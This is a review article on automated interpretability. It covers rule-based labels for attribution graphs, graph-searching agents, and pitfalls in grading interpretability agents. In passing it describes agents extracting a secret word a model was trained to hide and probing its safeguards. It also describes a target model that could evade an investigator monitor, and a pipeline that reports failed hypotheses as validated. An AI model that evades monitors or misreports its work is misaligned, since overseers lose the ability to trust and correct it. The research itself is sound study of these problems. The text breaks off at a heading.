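| The feature is in layer 7 or later and peaks almost entirely on function words such as "is" | "Say (X)", where X is a nearby content word |
| Activity is spread across the whole prompt | "(X) related" |
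| The feature is in layer 3 or earlier, or peaks mostly on content words | The content word with the highest activity |

Features that fit none of these get no name. Those with the same type and name form a supernode.

Anyone who doubts a rule-based label can look up the measurement that produced it, which isn't possible with a label from GPT-5 mini. The cutoffs came from trial and error on a few early graphs. Birardi and Paulo list the labels' sensitivity to these cutoffs as unmeasured, although they report in an appendix that moving each main cutoff by 10% reclassified no more than 1.5% of features.

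Expectations still influence the labels through the probes, because names have to come from words in them. No feature can be called "Houston" unless the model that wrote the probes used that word. The money sense of "capital" would be hard to detect with five probes about geography. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words, and they produced incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French ones.

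### How much of the graph has a name

On the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)".

**Replacement** is the fraction of the prompt's influence on the output that passes only through named features. **Completeness** is the fraction of each node's direct input that comes from named features, averaged over the nodes with more weight for those that influence the output more.

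Completeness is usually higher than replacement because it gives partial credit to nodes that receive only some of their input from error nodes. In the invented Dallas graph used earlier, sources other than error nodes supply 80% of the input to the output, 80% of the input to "say Austin" and 70% of the input to "Texas". Completeness is the weighted average of these shares, 0.79. Replacement is only 0.66, the share of influence that avoids error nodes entirely, because small losses at each step add up along a path.

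| Grouping of the Dallas graph | Named features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the Dallas graph, 47% of the influence passes at some point through something that the rules didn't name, compared with 70% for the human version on Neuronpedia. Dallas is harder than most graphs for the rules, which averaged 0.69 on replacement over 82 graphs. Even at that average, a narrative built only from the named steps would leave out nearly a third of the influence.

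The rules score higher than the human version on both measures, but they also label about 22 times as many features. Adding features to a group raises these scores whether or not they belong there. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so swapping "Texas" and "capital" would leave both scores unchanged.

### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo tested the names by using them to choose which features to change. For example, Gemma completes "The capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is" with "Indianapolis". When they suppressed the features named for Indiana and its capital and added the ones named for Minnesota and its capital from another graph, Gemma output "Saint", the start of "Saint Paul". They let attention change freely during the intervention, so the set-up didn't force the result.

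Only the Dallas graph had published human groups, so the comparison with people was limited to 49 swaps on that graph, each from another state to Texas. The rules' groups produced "Austin" in 40 cases and the human groups in 38, effectively a tie, but the human groups used about 4 added features per swap, compared with about 97 for the rules' groups. A control scored 0 of 49. It is described as random in the main text, but in the appendix it is the human features with their names shuffled. The shuffled version also added features with less than a third as much influence, so wrong names may not be the only reason it failed.

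The wider test covered four kinds of two-step question. In each, the features fell into three sets, for the item in the question, the middle step and the answer. Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of these sets. When a swap failed, they searched for a better strength, trying up to seven values and then six refinements. The random controls had the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside the relevant supernodes.

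| Question | Middle step only | All three sets | Best result after search | Random features after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 24.1% | 31.5% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 63.3% | 5.6% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 9.1% | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 1.1% | 3.3% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The first two columns use one fixed strength. The third counts a swap as successful if any setting worked, so it measures what the named features can do with the best setting for each pair. For state capitals, the best single combination (state and capital) succeeded in 43.6% of swaps. Choosing the best combination for each pair raised this to 69.8%, and searching over strengths added another three percentage points.

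Random features had three draws instead of seven combinations, but that can't account for most of the gap. For state capitals, random features averaged 4.6% before the search and 0.7% after it. One of these figures looks wrong, because a search that keeps the best result should never lower the score, but both are far below 72.8%.

A second control used the most influential features regardless of name and succeeded in 1% to 7% of swaps, but it had no combinations to choose from. In an earlier version of the Dallas test, the researchers let this control use the rules' names and try the same combinations. The 200 most influential features then reached 82%, the same as the rules' full groups. So the names helped in choosing which features to change together, but the hundreds of extra features the rules had named seem to have added little.

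The definition of success was also generous. A swap counted if any substantial word of the target answer appeared in the continuation, or if the first piece of text Gemma produced was part of that answer. Birardi and Paulo call one success with a painting a hit "in name only", because the original painter's name still dominated. They applied the same definition to the controls, so comparing swaps with controls is fairer than relying on the absolute rates.

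The first column is the most relevant to a narrative about two-step reasoning, because adding features named "Say (Austin)" will tend to produce "Austin" whatever role Texas played. Changing only the middle step worked well for books and in about a quarter of the state swaps, but hardly ever for paintings. Changing only the city succeeded in 8.3% of the state swaps. This is weak support for the first link of the chain, though the fixed strength was often too high and may have hidden some successes.

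Some failures show that a label was slightly off. A swap from Vermont to Kansas made Gemma write "Kansas is Hutchinson", but Hutchinson is a city in Kansas, not its capital. The "Kansas" group seems to represent places in the state. In another case, features for the company Oculus made Gemma name the company's headset, the Rift, instead of its founder, so a narrative that labeled this step "identifies the company" would be plausible but wrong.

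Random features removed the original answer much more often than they installed a new one. They removed it in 74% to 88% of cases across the four kinds of question, and did so more often than the named features for every kind except state capitals. So if an answer disappears when the Texas features are switched off, that is poor evidence that those features represent Texas. A successful swap is much better evidence, because random features almost never produce one.

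## Agents that answer questions by searching the graph

An agent can start from a question and fetch only the parts of the graph it needs, whereas a one-shot writer model receives a shortened version of the whole graph. Each tool call might return one node's label and its strongest incoming edges. The agent picks an edge, requests the node at the other end and repeats, much as a human analyst works backward from the output. Following several edges in a row is called multi-hop traversal.

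Researchers have made the same change for other long records. *SAFARI*, a system that looks for faults in the logs of AI agents, reads the logs through tool calls because loading a whole log dilutes a model's attention, and the longest logs don't fit in its context window.

An agent that fetches nodes on demand still can't retrieve nodes that were pruned from the graph. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, kept only the 4,096 most influential features in its graphs before the usual pruning, so an agent searching those graphs couldn't find the rest.

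The question also affects which parts of a record belong in the explanation. If an AI agent cancels a customer's reservation, "Which policy allowed this?" and "Where did the booking number come from?" need different evidence, and *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) treats them as separate tasks. That paper covers an agent's visible actions rather than a model's internals, but the same is true of attribution graphs. In the Dallas graph, answering "Did the model use the state?" requires the path through Texas, while answering "How much of the answer is unexplained?" requires the error nodes. A general narrative would probably answer only the first question.

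### Circuit Oracle

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), presented at two workshops of the machine learning conference ICML, applies this approach to attribution graphs. A user asks a question such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" and several agents search the graph for an answer. A spurious feature is one that happened to accompany the right answer in training but isn't a good reason for it.

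The agents are off-the-shelf language models with no extra training. For each task they receive a "skill", a plain-language prompt with the tools the task requires. A researcher can add a task by writing a new skill. One of the tools is steering, which amplifies or suppresses a feature in the target model, so the agents can intervene on the model as well as read the graph.

The first of the three test tasks is to find spurious features in probe circuits. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect something, such as whether a film review is positive. The graph of a probe circuit leads to the probe's score instead of the next word.

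*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) shows why such circuits are worth checking. In its graphs for a toxic-comment probe, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. Features in such an early layer tend to respond to particular words, so the probe may be reacting to vocabulary more than to hostility. A probe for sentiment in film reviews was harder to explain, perhaps because negation and metaphor spread the meaning over a whole sentence.

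In the second task, the agents have to find a secret word that the target model's developers trained it not to reveal, as in the party game Taboo. The third task concerns the target model's safeguards.

On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or beat methods designed for the task that don't use the graph. This is a good result for a general-purpose system, but it's hard to know how good, because in their abstract Tan and colleagues give no scores and don't name the target models, the agents' models or the competing methods. They also don't say where the system won and where it only tied. The abstract describes several agents but not how they divide the work, how many edges they can follow or what makes them stop.

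### One question, followed through a graph

The stopping rule and the choice of edges can determine the answer. The following example uses an invented graph to show what could go wrong, and does not describe how Circuit Oracle actually behaves.

A probe rates this review as positive: "A delight from start to finish. Premiered at Cannes." A user wants to know whether the rating depends on the mention of Cannes, which would be a spurious cue.

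| Receiving node | Source | Share of input |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's score | "praise" | 0.30 |
| Probe's score | "enjoyment" | 0.20 |
| Probe's score | 30 small features, 0.01 each | 0.30 |
| Probe's score | error nodes | 0.20 |
| "praise" | the word "delight" | 0.60 |
| "praise" | the word "Cannes" | 0.25 |
| "praise" | error nodes | 0.15 |
| "enjoyment" | the word "delight" | 0.80 |
| "enjoyment" | error nodes | 0.20 |
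| Each small feature | the word "Cannes" | 1.00 |

The agent first requests the strongest edges into the probe's score and gets edges from "praise" and "enjoyment". It follows the stronger edge back to "praise", whose strongest incoming edge comes from "delight". "Delight" is a word in the prompt, so the path is complete and the agent stops. It answers that the rating doesn't depend on the festival, because "delight" activates a feature for praise, which raises the score.

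Both links in this story are in the graph, but the path carries only 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 of the influence. Over all paths, "delight" supplies 0.18 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.34. "Cannes" supplies 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 through "praise" and 0.30 through the small features, for a total of 0.375. Error nodes supply the remaining 0.285. The agent's answer was wrong because "Cannes" is the largest single source.

The first tool call returned only the strongest edges, so it omitted most of the influence from "Cannes". The agent could still have noticed the edge from "Cannes" to "praise", but it had found a plausible path and didn't look for evidence against it.

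The agent could have checked all 30 small features, but it would be easier to give it a tool that returns the total influence of each word in the prompt. The matrix calculation that adds up paths of every length gives these totals. If the tool ran on the graph before pruning, one call would show 0.375 for "Cannes". The agent could then use traversal to find out how the influence reaches the output, rather than to decide which influences exist.

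Even the totals can point to the wrong features. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments on whether a model can detect a concept that researchers have inserted into its internal activity. Switching off the 200 features that most strongly promoted the answer "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection, but switching off fewer than 200 features that directly pushed against "Yes" cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. An agent that started at "Yes" and followed the strongest positive edges would have selected the wrong group. Steering would have revealed the mistake only if the agent had also tested features that it had no reason to include in its narrative.

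One way to make an agent look further is to have an ordinary program control the search. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faults in IT systems, the program chooses the next node and records what the language model has concluded so far. The model judges one node at a time, and later evidence can overturn an earlier judgement. Such a program could also count unexplored edges, so nobody would have to rely on the model to keep track of 30 small edges it had skipped.

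Two agent projects from September 2026 include more testing, though they study single features rather than paths through a graph. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) writes separate hypotheses about what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output and how the two are related. It tests them and revises any that fail. When a revision succeeds, the agent stores the lesson as a skill to use on later features, which saves work but could also carry over a bad lesson.

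In *SAEScientist-Bench*, the agent writes up to 64 texts per request to see which features respond, and the evaluator then tests the agent's choice on texts the agent hasn't seen. When an agent searches a whole graph, an evaluator could likewise test its explanation on evidence the agent didn't use to write it.

### Why a right answer doesn't prove the story

Answering "yes" to the question about Cannes would have been correct, but the agent could have reached that answer by reading the review and noticing that a festival has no bearing on quality. If half the probes in a test had a spurious feature, an agent that always answered "yes" would be right half the time.

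A hidden word is harder to guess, so a correct answer is better evidence that the agent found something. But the agent could name the word correctly and still invent its account of how the target model suppresses it. If the word is "moon", the agent might infer it from features for tides, night and orbits, then write that the target model represents "moon" in a middle layer and suppresses it near the output.

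The comparison with other methods gives a practical reason for this worry. If a method that never sees the graph gets the same score, that score doesn't require a correct reading of the graph. A useful control would be to give the agents a graph with shuffled labels or edges. If they still found the word, they weren't relying on the graph to find it.

An agent can also describe a probe correctly but wrongly assume that the model relies on the same features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates features that affect both the probe and the model's output from features that affect only the probe. In three cases, switching off the probe-only features left the model's output unchanged. An agent might find that a probe relies on festival names and wrongly infer that the model judges films by their festivals.

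The finding about the probe may also be unreliable. In another test from the same work, researchers switched off features that seemed to support a probe's predictions. About a third of the predictions flipped when they applied the probe to a reconstruction made from those features, but almost none flipped when they applied it to the model's actual activity. The reconstruction had left out most of the information the probe used.

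Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a model's internal state while misdescribing what the state does. In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns internal activity into text and a second rebuilds the activity from the text. Training rewards text that lets the second model rebuild the activity accurately. Naming the hidden word similarly identifies what the model is concealing but doesn't explain how.

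Šekrst and Geld judge the test of an explanation by whether it is independent of the explanation. In an example they take from Anthropic's work, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. Text from an autoencoder attributed this to a cached answer, and attribution graphs supported that account. This is stronger evidence than an agent can offer when it writes an explanation from a graph and then cites the same graph in support.

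The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied its release, also lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods Anthropic tried when assessing the model's alignment. The summary of the card mentions using graphs in the investigation, but not having an agent read them.

### KnowThyself: choosing the tool for the user

Users need to know what spurious features are to ask Circuit Oracle's example question about them. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat interface for people who want to inspect a model without writing code. A coordinating model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, rewrites the user's question. A router then compares the question with descriptions of the available tools and picks the closest match. The coordinating model explains the tool's result to the user.

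Two of the four tools show attention patterns and other internal activity, one retrieves passages from the research literature, and one measures toxicity and bias in a model's outputs. None reads attribution graphs, although the design allows other people to add a tool that does.

In one demonstration, a user asks how a Llama 2 model attends to the word "she". The user supplies no sentence, so the coordinating model writes one about Maria, who went to the library because she needed a book. The sample explanation says that "Maria" receives attention from itself, from "went" and from an end-of-text marker, which suggests that the model recognises Maria as the subject. The attention pattern alone doesn't show that, and nobody intervened on the model to check. The explanation, as printed in the paper, also doesn't discuss "she".

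The router can also cause errors. If it picks an unsuitable tool, the coordinating model can still write a fluent explanation of the result, and a user who doesn't know the tools is unlikely to notice. Prasai and colleagues list better routing between overlapping tasks as future work. They report two demonstrations and no accuracy measurements. KnowThyself therefore shows that a chat interface can connect these tools, but not how often its explanations are right.

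### The Oxford agenda: explain, then correct

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026), by Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposes a more ambitious system for experts in other fields. Barez describes it as an agenda rather than a finished system. A doctor, for instance, could ask why a medical model had advised against surgery, receive an explanation in medical terms and request a correction.

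An investigator model would be trained to answer questions about the target model's internal activity. An agent would choose when to use it and when to use other tools, including circuit tracing. One suggested tool comes from *Query Circuits*, a 2025 paper that Barez co-wrote. In that paper, 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on an exam question, so an explanation based on that circuit would leave about 40% of the performance unexplained.

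The agenda includes a search for contrary evidence, which the Cannes example lacked. If the patient is 72, age might have counted against surgery directly, or it might have activated a more general representation of risk. The agent would test the suspected components on young patients with many risk factors and old patients with few. It would stop once one hypothesis predicted the components' behaviour across varied cases, rather than when it found a complete path. Simpler agents that design their own experiments already exist.

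Barez would judge an explanation mainly by whether it helps experts catch errors. In the proposed trials, researchers plant errors in a model's predictions, then count how many the experts find with the explanation and how often it leads them to reject a correct prediction. This is a better measure than how convincing the text sounds. It doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true, since one that always blamed age would help doctors catch every error about age. The agenda therefore also calls for interventions to check that the cited factors affect the output.

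One of its own examples shows how hard the expert's part can be. A patient has a cough and breathlessness after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model gave little weight to the flight, and Barez presents jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which is an emergency. A doctor could draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation that correctly identifies a neglected factor, and in this system the doctor's correction would permanently change the model.

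The check on corrections has a weakness too. In one version, the system changes the target model's weights until the investigator model no longer detects an unwanted factor, such as a patient's hair colour. It then asks the investigator whether the factor is gone. The target model could pass by representing hair colour in a way that the investigator can't read. Barez also plans to test the target model's behaviour, including whether a model corrected for age relies on a substitute such as date of birth. Those tests are much more informative, because the system didn't train the target model to pass them.

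## A research agent explains six published circuits again

One way to test an agent's explanations is to give it circuits that people have already explained and compare the two accounts. Tal Haklay and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. Its explanations came fairly close to the published ones, but after looking into why, the researchers concluded that this kind of comparison can be systematically misleading.

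The agent doesn't have to find the circuit. It receives a list of the circuit's parts, mostly attention heads, along with 20 prompts for the task, and has to say what each part does. It studies one part at a time with four tools:

- A token counter numbers the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can point to the right word.
- An attention tool shows where a head attends from a chosen token.
- The logit lens converts a part's output into next-token probabilities, as if the model ended there.
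- Activation patching, which Mahale also used, swaps in a part's output from a different prompt.

In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses and requests experiments, stating the purpose of each. Its instructions require it to try patching before reaching a conclusion. Once every part has a description, Claude sorts the descriptions into groups and summarises each group, without running more experiments.

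### One round on head L9H9

The paper's appendix shows the agent investigating L9H9, the name mover in GPT-2 small that also appeared in Mahale's sentences about "Mary and John". In three example prompts, the head gave the recipient's name between 81% and 87% of its attention. The agent proposed that the head might find the recipient after a verb of giving, find whichever person isn't acting, or favour the person named first. It also considered that the head might rely on a fixed position in the sentence or on a mixture of meaning and grammar.

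The agent then designed experiments to separate these hypotheses, but one of the experiments could not tell them apart. To test whether the order of names mattered, it used "Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to" and a similar prompt about Kenneth and Ryan. In both, the recipient is also the first person named, so "finds the recipient" and "favours the first name" predict the same result.

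A different experiment happened to separate them. To test whether the verb mattered, the agent wrote sentences such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", where the first person named is the one acting. These sentences changed both the verb and the order, so an unexpected result would have had two possible causes. The agent also requested the attention from position 10 in all three verb sentences, although one is a word longer than the others, so at least one reading probably started from the wrong word.

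After further rounds, the agent concluded that L9H9 finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name. Patching the head had lowered the probability of the right answer by 8 to 16 percentage points. The agent had also replaced the people with companies and celestial bodies, and reported that the head didn't respond to them the same way.

Much of this agrees with the account by Wang and colleagues. But the agent, like Mahale's writer model, attributed to L9H9 work that the S-inhibition heads do. None of its tools shows how one head changes where another attends, which made this mistake hard to avoid. The agent also wrote that L9H9's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim no experiment had tested.

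### Six circuits and a judge

The circuits came from earlier papers. GPT-5, the judge model, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the human descriptions for the same circuit. The score is the share of parts that GPT-5 matched to the right group.

| Task | Target model | Parts | Human groups | Score for always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
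| "Mary and John" | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Completing an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Recalling an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Recalling what a box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

The last column, calculated from the published groups, shows how easy some of these tests are. On the box task, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so a system that gave every head that group's description would score 63%.

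Haklay and colleagues also had GPT-5 match the descriptions of whole groups and measured how much the agent's groups overlapped with the human ones. They ran the analysis of each part three times and the grouping five times per analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging about 14 calls and 4.5 rounds per part.

For comparison, a one-shot writer, also built on Claude Opus 4.1, received results from the same tools on ten prompts. The counterfactual prompts for patching were chosen at random. Both systems wrote explanations that were competitive with the human ones, but neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-shot writer, so designing its own experiments did not consistently help.

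### Why experiments help more on single features

Agents seem to do better against one-shot writers when they explain single features. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent's explanations with the single-pass labels on Neuronpedia, using GPT-5 for both. A language model wrote new sentences from each explanation, and the researchers counted how many strongly activated the feature. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, the rate was 67% for the agent's explanations and 12% for the Neuronpedia labels. The agent often narrowed a label that was too broad. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to contractions with "n't", but the agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no response, and narrowed the description to "can't".

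Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also reported that testing and revising explanations improved on one-shot labels. A revised explanation ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the agent's language model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because up to four revisions competed with one original. If four revisions and the original were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The ranking also used the same scores that had guided the revisions.

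The *SAGE* result is more convincing, though its main test resembles the experiments the agent had run while writing the explanation. The result may also show why the agent in the circuit study gained so little. In *SAGE*, an overly broad label scores worse because some text that fits the label fails to activate the feature. In the circuit study, the judge matches each explanation to one of a few published descriptions, so extra precision mostly doesn't improve the score. Once the judge can see that "name mover" is the closest option for L9H9, the agent gains nothing by finding out that the head ignores companies.

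In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) found that a testing stage modestly helped their agent explain circuits whose workings were already known. When the agent skipped this stage, its accuracy in naming the overall task fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the language model it used.

### Human labels can be too tidy

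A score based on published explanations counts every disagreement as the agent's mistake, which is fair only if the published explanation is right. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M, L2H6, as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't show this consistently. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

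Anyone who read in a narrative that this head "attends to the previous token" would expect it to do so more than 42% of the time. Still, 42% is a marked tendency given how many other tokens the head could attend to, and the head might attend to the previous token more regularly on the task's own prompts.

A larger example comes from the box task, whose prompts list which object is in which box and end with words such as "Box C contains the". The published account describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues retested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the right object in more than half of the examples. The best head did so in 90% and the worst in 2%. For five of the heads, the logit lens most often pointed to a wrong object from the prompt.

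The group might still do what the published account describes. One of the prompts lists seven objects, so a head that picked among them at random would choose the right one about 14% of the time, and most of the 40 heads did better. Many heads that each slightly favor the right object could together identify it reliably, and the label "value fetcher" would then fit the group even though it doesn't fit many of the individual heads.

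Either way, an agent could lose marks for reporting the irregular pattern accurately, while one that repeated the tidy label would get full marks.

### Comparing only conclusions

The judge sees only the explanation, not the work behind it. If the agent and the one-shot writer both conclude that a head copies the recipient's name, they get the same mark, even if only the agent checked the claim on new prompts.

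Haklay and colleagues consider this checking a key advantage of the agent. One of its test prompts was "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to", which keeps the grammar of the original task but removes the people. The agent ran such tests partly because its instructions told it to try new prompts, but the one-shot writer had no way to run them.

Scoring only conclusions also hides bad experiments. The agent's flawed test of name order on L9H9 did not lower its score, because its final explanation was close enough to the published one. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that instead checks whether the experiments form a coherent process, whether the results can be reproduced and whether the findings generalise. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed.

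### Claude already knew one of the answers

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the "Mary and John" circuit without giving it any experimental results. Claude named the paper and listed the heads with their roles. It got all three main name movers and all four S-inhibition heads right but made some mistakes elsewhere, such as adding two heads to the group that detects repeated names. The judge, GPT-5, could also describe much of the circuit from memory.

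Nothing in the agent's analysis revealed this. Claude never said it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the paper's terms, and its results didn't match the published account perfectly. The clearest hint was that the one-shot writer called L9H9 a "name mover". A researcher who hadn't asked Claude directly could easily have taken the results for discoveries. Khan and colleagues left both "Mary and John" circuits out of their benchmark for this reason.

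Claude may not need to remember a paper to get its answer right. Each time it was asked about the circuit for the box task, it said it didn't know of one, but it outlined how such a circuit would have to work. Some heads would link each object to its box, others would carry that information forward, and late heads would look up the box in question and copy its contents. This outline was broadly consistent with the published account.

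In one answer, Claude suggested that the final lookup in circuits of this kind typically happens in layers 8 to 11, but the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. A wrong guess about the layers wouldn't lower an agent's score, because the agent receives the list of heads and only has to describe their functions.

Guessing is especially easy when a task is simple and its likely steps follow from the prompt, as with the "Texas" group in the Dallas graph.

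### Corrupting the evidence by degrees

To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues added noise to every tool result for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The result is intact at α = 0 and completely replaced by its shuffled version at α = 1. Shuffling an attention pattern moves its percentages to the wrong words. If Claude were just reciting the paper, its explanations should be about equally good at every noise level.

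Both the agent and the one-shot writer performed well until α reached 0.7, then did much worse. Haklay and colleagues conclude that memory alone can't explain the results. They say that in the flat part of the curve, Claude may have fallen back on memory or may have recovered the real pattern from the noisy results.

An invented example suggests that the second reading is quite plausible. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 80% of its attention and "store" 1%, and shuffling swaps the two percentages.

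| Noise (α) | Attention to "Mary" | Attention to "store" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 0.7 | 24.7% | 56.3% |
| 0.9 | 8.9% | 72.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 80% |

At 0.7, this prompt alone would suggest that the head attends to "store". But if each prompt is shuffled differently, the false peak will fall on a different word each time, while the recipient's name will keep about a quarter of the attention. Comparing ten prompts would reveal this pattern at 0.7, but it would be much harder to see at 0.9. So a writer model that remembered nothing could also do well up to about 0.7 and fail above that.

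The drop at high noise shows that Claude doesn't ignore the evidence, but not how much its memory helped when the evidence was clean, as it was for the main scores. Heavy noise contradicts the published account as well as hiding it, and Claude might rely on its memory only when the evidence seems to agree.

A more direct test would be to mislabel the heads. Researchers could give Claude clean results from L10H7, which lowers the score of the name it attends to, and say they came from L9H9. If Claude then described a name mover, it would be relying on the label rather than the evidence.

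### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, putting one head's weights in place of the other's should barely change the target model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes. The researchers swapped these separately and defined the distance between two heads as

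distance = ½ × (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they write).

Each change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical. The researchers measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples. The 64 heads in the box task form 2,016 pairs.

They then calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads. For a single head, the score is

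s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. The average over all heads is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups, around 0 for groups that overlap, and negative if heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

| Task | Random | Human | Agent: mean (best) | One-shot: mean (best) |
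|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Object's colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The human experts' groups scored higher than the random ones on every task, which suggests that the check detects something real. Their scores are still low, so even these groups overlap a good deal. On average, the agent beat the one-shot writer on both "Mary and John" circuits but did slightly worse on the other three tasks, so its experiments again brought no consistent gain.

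Both systems may have beaten the random groups partly because of information they received at the start. Claude grouped the heads separately for each token position, and heads that do the same job usually act at the same position. As described, the random groups matched the systems' groups only in size. A fairer baseline would shuffle heads only within each position.

The check could help researchers choose among several runs when they have no published answer. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the human ones. On the fifth, the Pythia circuit, the correlation was only 0.03. Picking the best of many runs also favours runs that scored well by chance, particularly on the acronym task, which has only eight heads to group.

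Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, so the results leave out the task about years, where MLP layers compare the years. Two heads could also seem interchangeable because neither affects the output much, or because backup heads compensate for the swap. Two heads with the same function could seem different if they are in distant layers and each has weights suited to its usual input.

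The check's main limitation for narratives is that its score, like Birardi and Paulo's completeness score, doesn't depend on the words. On the box task, the human groups scored 0.17 even though many of the "value fetchers" don't individually behave as described. The check also doesn't detect memorised answers. If Claude had recited the published groups for "Mary and John" in GPT-2 small, it would have scored 0.21, well above the 0.03 that the agent averaged by running experiments.

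## Whether agents test what they write: a benchmark and a review of 30 projects

Published explanations are an unreliable standard for grading agents, because they can be too tidy and the writer model may have memorised them. Khan and colleagues avoided both problems by testing agents on small transformers built to carry out known programs. They also recorded each step of the agents' work to see whether an agent had tested an explanation before writing it down.

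### Circuits with known answers

The benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 transformers that do simple jobs such as counting, sorting and matching. Each job starts as a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. A compiler called Tracr can turn such a program directly into a transformer, but the resulting weights look nothing like those of a trained model. InterpBench, an earlier collection, therefore contains new transformers trained to do the same computation. Training kept each step of the program in a known place and penalised contributions from anywhere else.

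Khan and colleagues traced 163 parts of these models to the program variables they compute, and gave each part one of five tags and a short description of its role in the task.

| Tag | What the part does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a yes-or-no property of a token | MLP | 15 |
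| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

The agent receives the list of parts and some examples of inputs and outputs. It has to tag and describe each part, then state the overall task.

A part's name makes the right tag easier to guess, because it shows whether the part is an MLP layer or an attention head. Tagging every MLP layer "mapper" and every attention head "aggregator" would be right for 104 of the 163 parts, or 64%.

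### The HyVE loop

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE (short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), works on one part at a time. It plans an observation, writes and runs Python code to make it, and summarises the result. It then proposes a hypothesis about what the part does and writes more code to test it by intervening on the part. It decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, with instructions to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous. After a refutation, it tries again with the failed hypothesis in view.

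HyVE sees the five tags only after it has finished with every part, so they can't steer its hypotheses.

HyVE allows three hypotheses per part and five attempts at running code in each stage. If none of the hypotheses passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation and moves on. But the published instructions for the final stages describe all the hypotheses as validated, and the output has no field for marking one as tentative. A hypothesis that failed its only test can therefore appear in the finished explanation with no sign that it failed.

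### The fraction of x so far

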